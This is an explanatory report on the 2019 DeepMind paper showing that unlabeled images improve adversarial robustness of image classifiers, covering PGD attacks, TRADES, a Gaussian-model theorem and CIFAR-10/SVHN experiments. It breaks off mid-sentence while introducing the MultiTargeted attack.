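# Unlabeled Data for Adversarial Robustness: The 2019 DeepMind Paper by Uesato, Alayrac, Huang, Stanforth, Fawzi and Kohli

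## Background: why robust classifiers seemed to need more labels

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if it keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Most research on adversarial robustness concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. By 2018 researchers could train fairly robust classifiers, but their method worked far better on the training images than on new ones, and a theoretical result suggested that closing this gap would take much larger training sets. Such sets are expensive because people have to label the images by hand. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, asked whether the extra images needed labels and introduced unsupervised adversarial training (UAT), a method that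 can use mostly unlabeled images.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation radius

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a trained network classified correctly, picked a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change to the image that would make the network assign it to that class. The search succeeded for every network and every image they studied, and the changes were hard to see. They altered pictures of various objects so that AlexNet, a prominent image classifier of the time, classified all of them as ostriches.

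Random noise does much less harm than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, the classifier was still right about half the time under random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as strong made it misclassify every image. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some that Szegedy and colleagues had trained on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

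To compare how robust classifiers are, researchers have to fix how large a change to the image they allow. They usually limit the change to any single pixel value, and this limit is called the perturbation radius ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified this measure by noting that a digital image typically stores each value in steps of 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than one step. They also explained why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies n pixel values by weights of average size m and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by εmn. The total effect of the same ε therefore grows with the number of pixels.

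Much of the work in this report uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The standard perturbation radius on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which means each pixel value may change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

A classifier's natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so in practice robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack. A stronger attack gives a lower figure, and accuracy against the worst permitted changes may be lower still.

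### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a fast attack that takes a single step. It computes how the classifier's loss (a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability) would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps:

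$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after t steps, y is its true label, θ is the network's parameters, L is the loss and α is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss changes with each pixel, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ keeps every pixel within ε of its original value.

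PGD became the standard attack through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly the same every time. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. They then built the attack into training, which gives a minimization over a maximization:

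$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the permitted change δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images. In each round of this procedure, called adversarial training, PGD alters a batch of images to attack the latest version of the network, and the training step adjusts θ so that the network assigns the altered images to their original classes. Both steps use the true label y, since the attack pushes the network's prediction away from y and the training step moves it back.

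Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on adversarial examples from their one-step attack, which cut the error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9% on handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger radii a network could learn the one-step examples and still have no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD worked better. Their CIFAR-10 network trained this way had an accuracy of 87.3% on unmodified images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, measured the accuracy of a network with ordinary training as 96.0% on unmodified images and 0.0% under attack.

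### The gap between training and test images

The Mądry network's robust accuracy was 46% on test images but, as Uesato and colleagues point out, close to 100% on the 50,000 training images. The low test accuracy therefore can't be explained by the network being too small for the task or by PGD training not working well enough. Natural accuracy fell much less from training to test images.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, supplied a way to locate the loss. They split the robust error (the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under attack) into two parts:

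$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the border between two classes for a permitted change to move them across. The Mądry network had a robust error of 54.2% on test images, made up of 12.7 points of natural error and 41.5 points of boundary error, so most of the failures were on images it classified correctly without an attack.

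The two parts can pull against each other. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line whose class alternates at intervals of ε. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly makes no natural errors, yet an attacker can flip every one of its answers. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no attack can make it worse. Their training method, TRADES, therefore gives each part its own term and lets the user set the balance:

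$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\right]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unmodified images. The second penalizes the network when its predictions for an altered image x′ and the original x differ. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on the second term. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 1 to 6 lowered natural accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61% under twenty steps of PGD. The Mądry network scored 47.04% in the same test, slightly above its original figure because the attack settings differed. TRADES was a clear improvement, but it still misclassified more than four in ten test images under attack.

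### More data as the remedy

When a classifier does well on its training set but badly on new images, the obvious remedy is more training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed that a classifier can need far more data to be robust than to reach high natural accuracy. They analyzed a simple two-class problem in which one labeled example is enough to reach 99% natural accuracy. Reaching 99% robust accuracy requires a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions, which for an image is the number of pixel values. This is true for any learning algorithm.

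Schmidt and colleagues were careful about extending their result from two clouds of points to real images. In a second artificial problem, where every input value is one of two extremes, a simple rounding step removed the need for extra data. The amount of extra data that robustness requires therefore depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of different sizes from real image collections. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, natural accuracy leveled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. They suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly.

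Hendrycks and colleagues first ran adversarial training on ImageNet, a large labeled collection with 1,000 classes, after shrinking its images to 32 by 32 pixels. They then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for just five passes through the data. Robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.4%, while natural accuracy hardly changed (87.1% against 87.3%). In a test with a smaller network, removing the 153 ImageNet classes related to those of CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by only about one percentage point. Very little of the benefit therefore came from learning what cats or trucks look like. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that simply training on more natural images increases robustness, although all the images they used had labels.

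### The authors, and Fawzi's work on robustness

The DeepMind paper came out as a preprint in May 2019 and appeared that year in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The preprint lists Jonathan Uesato, Jean-Baptiste Alayrac, Po-Sen Huang, Robert Stanforth, Alhussein Fawzi and Pushmeet Kohli. The first three contributed equally and are in random order, according to a note on its first page. The proceedings list Alayrac first and Uesato second, and put Fawzi ahead of Stanforth. Zhang and colleagues cite the same work under Stanforth's name. The paper doesn't state who did what, so there is no basis for crediting any particular part of it to Fawzi.

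Fawzi had by then worked on the theory of robustness for several years. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved an upper limit on how robust a classifier can be and worked it out for linear and quadratic classifiers. When the classes are hard to tell apart, no classifier of either type resists adversarial changes, even if its accuracy is good. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) linked a classifier's resistance to adversarial changes with its resistance to random ones. Fawzi also co-developed DeepFool, an attack that Zhang and colleagues used to test TRADES.

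The most general of these results came from Fawzi's time at DeepMind. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth process generates the images and derived limits on robustness that hold for any classifier. Schmidt and colleagues objected that these limits would apply equally to human vision, which adversarial examples often do not fool. They added that the limits would remain even with unlimited training data, whereas the problem on CIFAR-10 was that robustness did not carry over from training images to test images. This is a good objection for CIFAR-10 in 2018, since a limit on every classifier cannot explain why the same network resists attacks on one set of images and fails on another. But it does not refute the theorem, because there may well be a limit above the robustness that 50,000 images allow. The 2019 paper follows Schmidt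 and colleagues in treating robustness as a problem of too little data, and it uses their two-class problem for its own theorem.

Fawzi later turned to the automated discovery of algorithms. Kahn (2025) reports in *Former Google DeepMind researchers secure $5 million seed round for new company* that Fawzi led the DeepMind team behind AlphaTensor, which in 2022 found new ways to multiply matrices. The team followed it in 2023 with FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator discards the wrong ones. In September 2025 Fawzi launched Hiverge, a company in Cambridge, England, that uses AI to design algorithms for businesses. Alhussein's brother Hamza Fawzi, a co-author of the 2018 paper, is one of the cofounders.

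### More labels, or only more inputs?

The theorem by Schmidt and colleagues gives the number of labeled examples that robustness requires. Because each example is an input together with its label, the theorem does not show whether the inputs or the labels are the limiting factor.

The difference matters because labeled data costs much more than unlabeled data. A program can collect millions of images from the web, but people must be paid to label them, and labels are particularly expensive in fields such as medicine. CIFAR-10 itself is a hand-labeled selection from a much larger collection of images gathered by web search.

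Semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labeled set with a large unlabeled one, already offered two techniques. One trains the network to give the same prediction for an unlabeled image and a slightly altered copy of it, whatever that prediction is. The other uses a classifier trained on the labeled images to guess classes for the unlabeled ones, then trains on those guesses, called pseudo-labels, as if they were human labels. Researchers had developed both techniques mainly to raise natural accuracy. For that purpose, pseudo-labels have an obvious weakness, since a classifier trained on them also learns their mistakes.

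Robustness might depend less on labels, and the TRADES objective shows why. Its second term compares two of the network's predictions and does not use the label y. Zhang and colleagues note in their revised text, which cites the DeepMind paper, that unlabeled images can therefore improve the estimate of that term. The first term needs labels, but it concerns natural accuracy, which was already fairly high and takes less data to learn. Uesato and colleagues therefore asked how much more robust accuracy a classifier with a few thousand labeled images gains from a fixed number of additional images if they come with labels than if they come without.

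## How unsupervised adversarial training works

Unsupervised adversarial training starts from a small change to the way Zhang and colleagues split the robust error for TRADES. Their split is exact, but computing it takes labels, because the boundary error counts only images that the classifier gets right until someone alters them. Uesato and colleagues instead count every image whose predicted class an attacker can change, whether or not the original prediction was right. This gives an upper bound:

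$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} \;\le\; \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \ne f(x)\}\right]$$

The last term is the share of images x for which some permitted x′ gets a different prediction from x. The bound holds because every image that the classifier gets wrong under attack counts in at least one of the two terms. If the classifier was already wrong without the attack, the natural error includes the image. If it was right, the attack must have changed the prediction, so the last term includes the image. An image that is misclassified even without an attack, and whose prediction an attack can change, counts in both terms, so the right-hand side can be larger than the left.

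Uesato and colleagues call the last term the smoothness loss. Like the second term of TRADES, it contains no true label, so unlabeled images are enough to estimate it.

The Mądry network has about 13 points of natural error and 41 of boundary error. Its smoothness loss is therefore between 41 and 54 points, reaching 54 only if every misclassified image is also unstable. Halving the boundary error would add about 20 points of robust accuracy, while removing all the natural error would add at most 13.

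A low smoothness loss does not by itself make a classifier useful, since a classifier that gives every image the same class has a smoothness loss of zero. Labels are still needed to connect predictions with the right classes. Uesato and colleagues expected a small labeled set to be enough for that, and expected to train for smoothness mostly on unlabeled images.

### Online targets

The smoothness loss counts changed predictions, and a count has no useful gradient. Training therefore needs a differentiable substitute. In the first variant, unsupervised adversarial training with online targets (UAT-OT), it is

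$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{OT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta(\cdot|x)$ is the list of class probabilities the network gives for image x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p\|q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they differ more. The first list is the target, called "online" because the network recomputes it at every step from its current parameters. This loss term is almost the same as the second term of TRADES, except that UAT-OT estimates it on unlabeled images.

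The hat on $\hat\theta$ marks a copy of the parameters that the training step treats as constant. Without this fixed copy, training could reduce the divergence by moving the target toward the prediction for the altered image, as well as by moving that prediction toward the target. The easiest way to make the two agree everywhere is to stop distinguishing the classes. For example, a network that gives all classes equal probability on every unlabeled image has zero loss. It would also have zero loss with a fixed target, but the gradient would not pull the target toward equal probabilities. TRADES is less exposed to this problem because all its images have labels, and the first term of its objective penalizes low probability on the correct class.

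### Fixed targets and the combined method

The second variant, with fixed targets (UAT-FT), takes advantage of the fact that natural accuracy needs less data than robust accuracy. It first trains a base classifier on the labeled images in the ordinary way, without attacks. This classifier then assigns a pseudo-label $\hat y(x)$ to each unlabeled image, and a second network goes through adversarial training on the pseudo-labels:

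$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{FT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p_\theta(\hat y(x)\,|\,x')\right]$$

This is the usual loss of adversarial training with ŷ in place of y. With enough unlabeled images, the second network should give unmodified images the same labels as the base classifier does and keep those labels within the perturbation radius. Ordinary training makes sense for the base classifier because it only labels unmodified images, and adversarial training would lower its accuracy on those.

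UAT-OT can change its targets as the network improves, but these targets provide little information early in training, when the network is still inaccurate. UAT-FT's targets are informative from the first step but never improve. The third variant, UAT++, uses both losses. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, describe UAT++ as adversarial training on labels and pseudo-labels with an added smoothness penalty.

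All three variants minimize a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{unsup}}(\theta)$$

The first part of the training loss is the loss on labeled images. The second is $\mathcal{L}^{\text{OT}}$, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{FT}}$ or both, with a weight λ that Uesato and colleagues set to 5. A larger λ puts more weight on this second part, whereas in TRADES a larger λ puts less weight on smoothness. The unlabeled set can also include the labeled images without their labels.

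One of the conference reviewers found the account of the two strategies hard to follow and suggested pseudocode. In outline, a training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labeled images and a batch of unlabeled ones.
2. Get a target for each unlabeled image. UAT-OT runs the current network on the unmodified image and holds the output fixed, UAT-FT looks up the stored pseudo-label, and UAT++ does both.
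3. Run ten steps of PGD on each image to find a permitted change that moves the network's prediction away from the target.
4. Compute the weighted sum of the losses and adjust θ to reduce it.

### What came from virtual adversarial training

UAT-OT uses a loss that Miyato, Maeda and colleagues had proposed four years earlier in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015). Their method finds the change to an input that most alters the model's own prediction, then trains the model to resist that change. They called it "virtual" adversarial training (VAT) because the model's current prediction replaces the missing label. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), a fuller account by Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, gives the loss with the target held at the current parameters, as in UAT-OT.

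Miyato and colleagues aimed instead for higher natural accuracy from few labels, and a rough attack was enough for that. They limited the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) instead of the change to any one pixel. The KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the image is unmodified, so its gradient there is also zero and gives no starting direction for finding the worst change of a given length. VAT therefore takes a tiny random step first and computes the gradient from there. Repeating this process, called power iteration, leads to the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. Miyato and colleagues found that more than one repetition brought no substantial improvement. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, a small network had a natural error of 14.87% with VAT, compared with 18.56% when trained with random perturbations.

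One gradient step is too few for robustness. Uesato and colleagues adapted VAT to the per-pixel limit by replacing its search with a single gradient step of size ε, and found that UAT-OT, which takes ten steps, was clearly more robust. The two losses have the same form, so the stronger attack is probably the reason. Earlier work on labeled images also found that networks trained on one-step attacks can remain defenseless against PGD. In the DeepMind implementation, the attack also works against a single class, the one that the network ranks first. The loss for a single class generally has a gradient at the unmodified image, so the attack doesn't get stuck at the start.

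In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Uesato and colleagues, Reviewer 2 noted that the regularizer already existed, in VAT for unlabeled data and in TRADES for adversarial training, and that the paper combined the two. The same reviewer called the theoretical and empirical analysis new. This is a fair description of UAT-OT. UAT-FT doesn't use the regularizer, but it trains on pseudo-labels, an even older approach that Carmon and colleagues call one of the oldest frameworks in semi-supervised learning. The paper's contribution was toon run a strong attack on unlabeled images to improve robustness, to measure how much worse the results are without the missing labels, and to prove that in one simple problem they are only slightly worse. Reviewer 3 credited it as the first work to show, in theory and in experiments, that unlabeled data helps robust learning. Three other groups, including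 Carmon and colleagues, were working on the idea independently at about the same time.

### The Gaussian model

The theorem concerns the two-class problem of Schmidt and colleagues, known as the Gaussian model. A label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of d numbers:

$$x = y\mu + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The points in one class cluster around μ and those in the other around −μ. The noise z has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Schmidt and colleagues set the length of μ to √d, so a typical coordinate of μ is about 1 in size. They allow σ to be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. In high dimensions, the noise in any one coordinate can therefore be much larger than the signal, although all the coordinates together identify the class almost perfectly.

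A linear classifier with weights w predicts the label of x from the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$, the sum of x's coordinates, each multiplied by its weight. The ideal weights point in the direction of μ. Given a single labeled example, the obvious guess is w = yx, which equals μ plus noise. With high probability, this guess already gives 99% natural accuracy.

Robustness requires a much better guess. Scale w to length 1 and let α be the angle between w and μ. The average score on the correct side is then √d cos α, and random noise moves it by only about σ. An attacker who can shift every coordinate by ε can move it by up to ε√d, because many small shifts add up. A classifier is therefore safe once cos α exceeds ε by a small margin. Averaging n labeled examples gives

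$$\cos\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}$$

For this to reach ε, n has to be of the order of ε²σ². With σ proportional to $d^{1/4}$, that is of the order of ε²√d, the rate that appears in the bounds of Schmidt and colleagues:

$$n \ge c_1\, \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{robust error} \le 1\% \text{ with high probability}$$

$$n \le c_2\, \frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{expected robust error} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{d}\right)$$

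The constants c₁ and c₂ do not depend on d or ε. The first line applies to the averaging method just described. The second applies to every learning algorithm when μ is drawn at random and the noise is at the $d^{1/4}$ level. An error of one half is no better than ignoring the input.

### One label and many unlabeled points

Theorem 1 of Uesato and colleagues replaces all but one of the labeled examples with unlabeled ones. The algorithm is a version of UAT-FT. It builds a base classifier from the one labeled example, uses it to assign a pseudo-label ŷ to each of m unlabeled points, and averages the products ŷx to get the final weights. With high probability the resulting classifier has a robust error of at most 1% if

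$$m \ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for a fixed constant c. The number of inputs grows at the same rate as with full labeling. No method could do much better, because the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds for fully labeled data, and removing labels cannot make the problem easier.

The proof begins by splitting the average into signal and noise:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \hat y_i x_i = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \hat y_i y_i\right)\mu + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \hat y_i z_i$$

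Each correct pseudo-label adds a copy of μ and each wrong one subtracts a copy. If 99% are correct, the bracket is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The mistakes shorten the signal slightly, but it still points along μ. If the pseudo-labels were independent of the noise, the second term would have length about σ√(d/m), which shrinks as m grows. The average would then turn toward μ, and cos α would rise above ε.

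But the pseudo-labels depend on the noise, since the base classifier computes them from the noisy points. Uesato and colleagues therefore use worst-case bounds. They bound the length of the noise term over all $2^m$ possible sign assignments, and they bound how far the noise can cancel the signal by supposing that each pseudo-label has whichever sign does the most harm. Enough of the signal remains to keep the weights aligned with μ, and a lemma from Schmidt and colleagues turns that alignment into an upper bound on the robust error.

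The appendix gives the condition with its constant as m ≥ 256ε²√d, for σ up to $d^{1/4}/32$ and ε between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and 1/4. With d = 10⁸ and ε = 1/4, this comes to 256 × (1/16) × 10⁴ = 160,000 unlabeled points. Schmidt and colleagues' corresponding guarantee for labeled points has a constant of 64, which gives 40,000. By these two guarantees, replacing labeled points with unlabeled ones takes at most four times as many.

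Neither figure estimates how much data the problem really requires, because the constants are very generous. At d = 10⁸ the largest noise allowed is σ ≈ 3.1, and the formula for cos α gives about 0.30 for a single labeled example, which is more than ε. The extra data becomes necessary in higher dimensions. At d = 10¹² one labeled example gives a cos α of only about 0.03, and the theorem's condition is met with 16 million unlabeled points. The theorem establishes how fast the required amount of data grows, and that it grows at the same rate with and without labels.

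### How far the theorem reaches

The guarantee is weak for very small perturbations. When ε is at most $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, the theorem in the appendix requires only 100 unlabeled points, but its bound on the probability of failure includes the term $0.996^m$, where m is the number of unlabeled points. This term is about 0.67 for m = 100, so the theorem guarantees success only about a third of the time. The term doesn't fall below 1% until m reaches about 1,150. This case matters little, since Schmidt and colleagues show that one labeled example is enough for such small perturbations. However, the guarantee is also weak at the lower end of the next range of ε, where the formula 256ε²√d gives just 16 points.

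The proof also assumes a base classifier that is more than 99% accurate. In the Gaussian model, one label is enough to reach that accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 even ordinary training on all 50,000 labels reaches only about 96%. The requirement comes from worst-case steps in the proof rather than from the problem itself, since Carmon and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a base classifier that may be wrong up to a third of the time.

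A harder limitation to remove is that the Gaussian model suits unlabeled data so well. The points vary far more along the line through μ and −μ than in any other direction, so with enough of them, a technique that finds the direction of greatest variation, such as principal component analysis, can locate that line without labels. Carmon and colleagues note that this works too. Labels are then needed only to tell which end belongs to which class. Photographs of cats and dogs do not fall into two such simple clusters. A base classifier may also consistently mistake particular kinds of cat for dogs, and more unlabeled images of the same kinds would not average out that error.

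The theorem covers a linear classifier trained by averaging, using an algorithm that generates no adversarial examples. It supports the idea behind UAT-FT but does not cover PGD, neural networks or UAT-OT. Reviewer 1 asked what happens to UAT-OT in the Gaussian model, or at least why it is harder to analyze.

A proof for UAT-OT would have to rule out that training ends at a classifier that is stable but inaccurate. Such a classifier exists in the example with d = 10⁸, ε = 1/4 and σ ≈ 3.1. If every coordinate of μ is 1 or −1, a classifier that uses only one coordinate gives a stable prediction for about 94% of points, because the noise puts most points so far from zero that a shift of 1/4 cannot change the sign. But its prediction is correct for only about 63% of points. In UAT-FT, the pseudo-labels exclude this classifier because they contain information about the classes from the start.

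Reviewer 2 complained, more practically, that the theorem gives a sufficient number of unlabeled points but the submission did not connect this number to the experiments. In the experiments, adding unlabeled images had different effects on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and UAT++ did worse than the baseline on SVHN when there were few unlabeled images. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer wrote that it had addressed the major concerns about the mismatch between theory and results.

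## What the experiments measured

Uesato and colleagues compared labeled and unlabeled images directly by hiding most of the labels in two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. They later replaced the unlabeled CIFAR-10 images with web images that had not been hand-selected.

### Few labels

On CIFAR-10 they kept the labels of 4,000 training images and added up to 32,000 images without labels. On SVHN they kept 1,000 labels and added up to 60,000 unlabeled images. The baselines, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, saw only the labeled images. The supervised oracle saw the same images as UAT, but with all the true labels. The perturbation radius was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 of the pixel range (about 2.5/255) on SVHN, and the attack was twenty steps of PGD. With the largest number of unlabeled images, robust accuracy was as follows:

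| Model | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline, labeled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| UAT++ | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| Supervised oracle | 55.5% | 86.2% |

UAT++ did best of the three variants. UAT-FT did much better than UAT-OT on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabeled images, and about as well on SVHN. Even UAT-OT beat the baselines by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on SVHN. It beat VAT, which uses a one-step attack, by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 but only 1.6 on SVHN, probably because one step is nearly enough within the small radius used for SVHN. UAT-OT was also the least stable variant. In some runs the network memorized the labeled images and gave all classes equal probability on everything else. The fixed copy of the target is meant to prevent this collapse.

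In the published version, all the UAT models beat the baselines at every number of unlabeled images tested, including on SVHN, where Reviewer 2 had seen UAT++ fall short.

In the abstract, Uesato and colleagues write that UAT captures over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labeled images would bring. In the main text they put the share at 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 97.9% on SVHN. These figures are too high. They are close to the ratios of the final accuracies (54.1/55.5 and 84.4/86.2), which give UAT credit for accuracy that the baseline already had. By that measure the SVHN baseline would capture 77% of the improvement without seeing a single unlabeled image. The actual shares of the improvement are

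$$\frac{54.1-32.5}{55.5-32.5} \approx 94\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{84.4-66.0}{86.2-66.0} \approx 91\%$$

Even allowing for rounding in the published accuracies, both shares are below 95%. The correction hardly changes the conclusion, because the extra images raised robust accuracy by about 20 points and the lack of labels reduced that gain by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on SVHN.

The experiments used more labels than the headline numbers include. For each dataset, Uesato and colleagues set aside 10,000 labeled images for validation, which they used to choose the learning-rate schedule and loss weights and to pick the best version of each network during training. Someone with only 4,000 labels could not do this, so 54.1% is probably higher than they would get in practice. The baselines and the oracle were presumably tuned the same way, so the comparison between them should still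 be fair.

Robust accuracy fell slowly at first as the number of labels decreased. It was 51.9% with 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000, still well above the baseline's accuracy with 4,000.

Reviewer 1 asked whether UAT also helps when the limit applies to the overall length of the change instead of to each pixel. The published version includes such a test at a radius of 0.87. Uesato and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 53.9% for the oracle and 55.2% for UAT, which would mean that the network did better without the labels. But they also write that UAT gained 21 points and captured over 90% of the oracle's improvement. That fits only if the oracle had the higher accuracy, so they may have swapped the two figures by mistake. Either way, UAT is within 1.3 points of the oracle, so the benefit does not seem to depend on the per-pixel limit.

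### Wrong pseudo-labels

To test how much wrong pseudo-labels matter, Uesato and colleagues split the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images not held out for validation in half. They trained base classifiers on one half and ran UAT on the other, with 4,000 images labeled and 16,000 unlabeled.

The researchers produced label errors in two ways. For random errors, they replaced a share of the correct labels with a randomly chosen wrong class. For correlated errors, which are closer to what happens in practice, they trained the base classifier on 500 to 20,000 images and used its pseudo-labels, of which 48% were wrong with the fewest images and 7% with the most.

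Robust accuracy changed little as random label errors rose from 1% to 20%, or as correlated errors rose from 7% to 23%. With half the labels randomly wrong, it fell by less than 10 points and remained 8.0 points above the best baseline without unlabeled images. With 48% correlated errors, the advantage was 6.3 points. The theorem requires a base classifier with over 99% accuracy, but these results show that UAT-FT needs much less on CIFAR-10.

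Correlated errors harmed ordinary training on pseudo-labels far more. Natural accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels, or about 32 points as the error rate rose from 7% to 48%.

Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the smoothness loss. If a picture of a cat has the pseudo-label "dog", training on it pushes the network toward the wrong class, but also toward giving the same answer for every permitted change to the picture. Most of the robust error on test images comes from unstable predictions, so the gain in stability can outweigh the harm from the wrong label. UAT-OT uses no pseudo-labels, so errors in them do not affect it.

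This is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out another explanation. Even the oracle misclassifies more than 40% of test images under attack. A weak base classifier probably makes most of its mistakes on difficult images, and the network would misclassify many of those under attack even if it had trained on correct labels. Wrong pseudo-labels on such images would lower natural accuracy but reduce robust accuracy only slightly.

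### Images from the web

The experiments described so far took their unlabeled images from CIFAR-10. People had picked these images to fit one of ten classes and had rejected line drawings and pictures that showed the object more than once. Images collected from the web would not be filtered this way, so Uesato and colleagues turned to 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. Its creators had run image searches for about 75,000 words and kept the results without checking them.

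Most of these images are unrelated to the ten classes, so Uesato and colleagues filtered them automatically. They kept an image only if its search word was a class name or a more specific term for it, according to the dictionary database WordNet. About 2 million images remained, half of them for "dog". They then removed near-duplicates of the CIFAR-10 test images, found by comparing GIST features, a numerical summary of a picture's layout. A classifier with 96.0% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 estimated how likely each image was to belong to the class of its search word. They dropped images with a probability below 0.5 and kept the highest-scoring 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 in each class, which gave sets of 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 images. Some classes had fewer than 50,000 suitable images, so they filled the largest set with random duplicates. Carmon and colleagues, who used the same collection,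 gave their selection model an eleventh class for irrelevant images.

A test image is no longer a fair test if the training set contains a near-duplicate of it. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019), which also takes its training images from this collection, describes many images in it that differ from test images only in contrast, cropping or a watermark. For the first version of their paper, Uesato and colleagues removed only the CIFAR-10 images themselves. Their highest score under the strongest attack was 56.55% in that version and 56.30% in the final one, which suggests that near-duplicates had not inflated it much.

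A good deal of human labeling went into selecting these images, although Uesato and colleagues call them uncurated. The search word is a rough label, and the classifier used for filtering was trained on CIFAR-10's labels.

With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 32,000 images from the set of 200,000, UAT++ reached 48.6% robust accuracy. This was 16.2 points above TRADES without extra images and 5.5 points below UAT++ with unlabeled CIFAR-10 images, so the web images gave about three quarters of the gain that the unlabeled CIFAR-10 images did. Someone with only 4,000 labels would probably see a smaller gain, because the filtering classifier would also be limited to those labels.

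### The MultiTargeted attack

All these results come from the twenty-step attack. For their largest experiment, Uesato and colleagues also used a stronger attack called MultiTargeted, which Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) describe in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*.

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest one. Let $z_y$ be the score of the true class. A common form of PGD changes the image so as to raise

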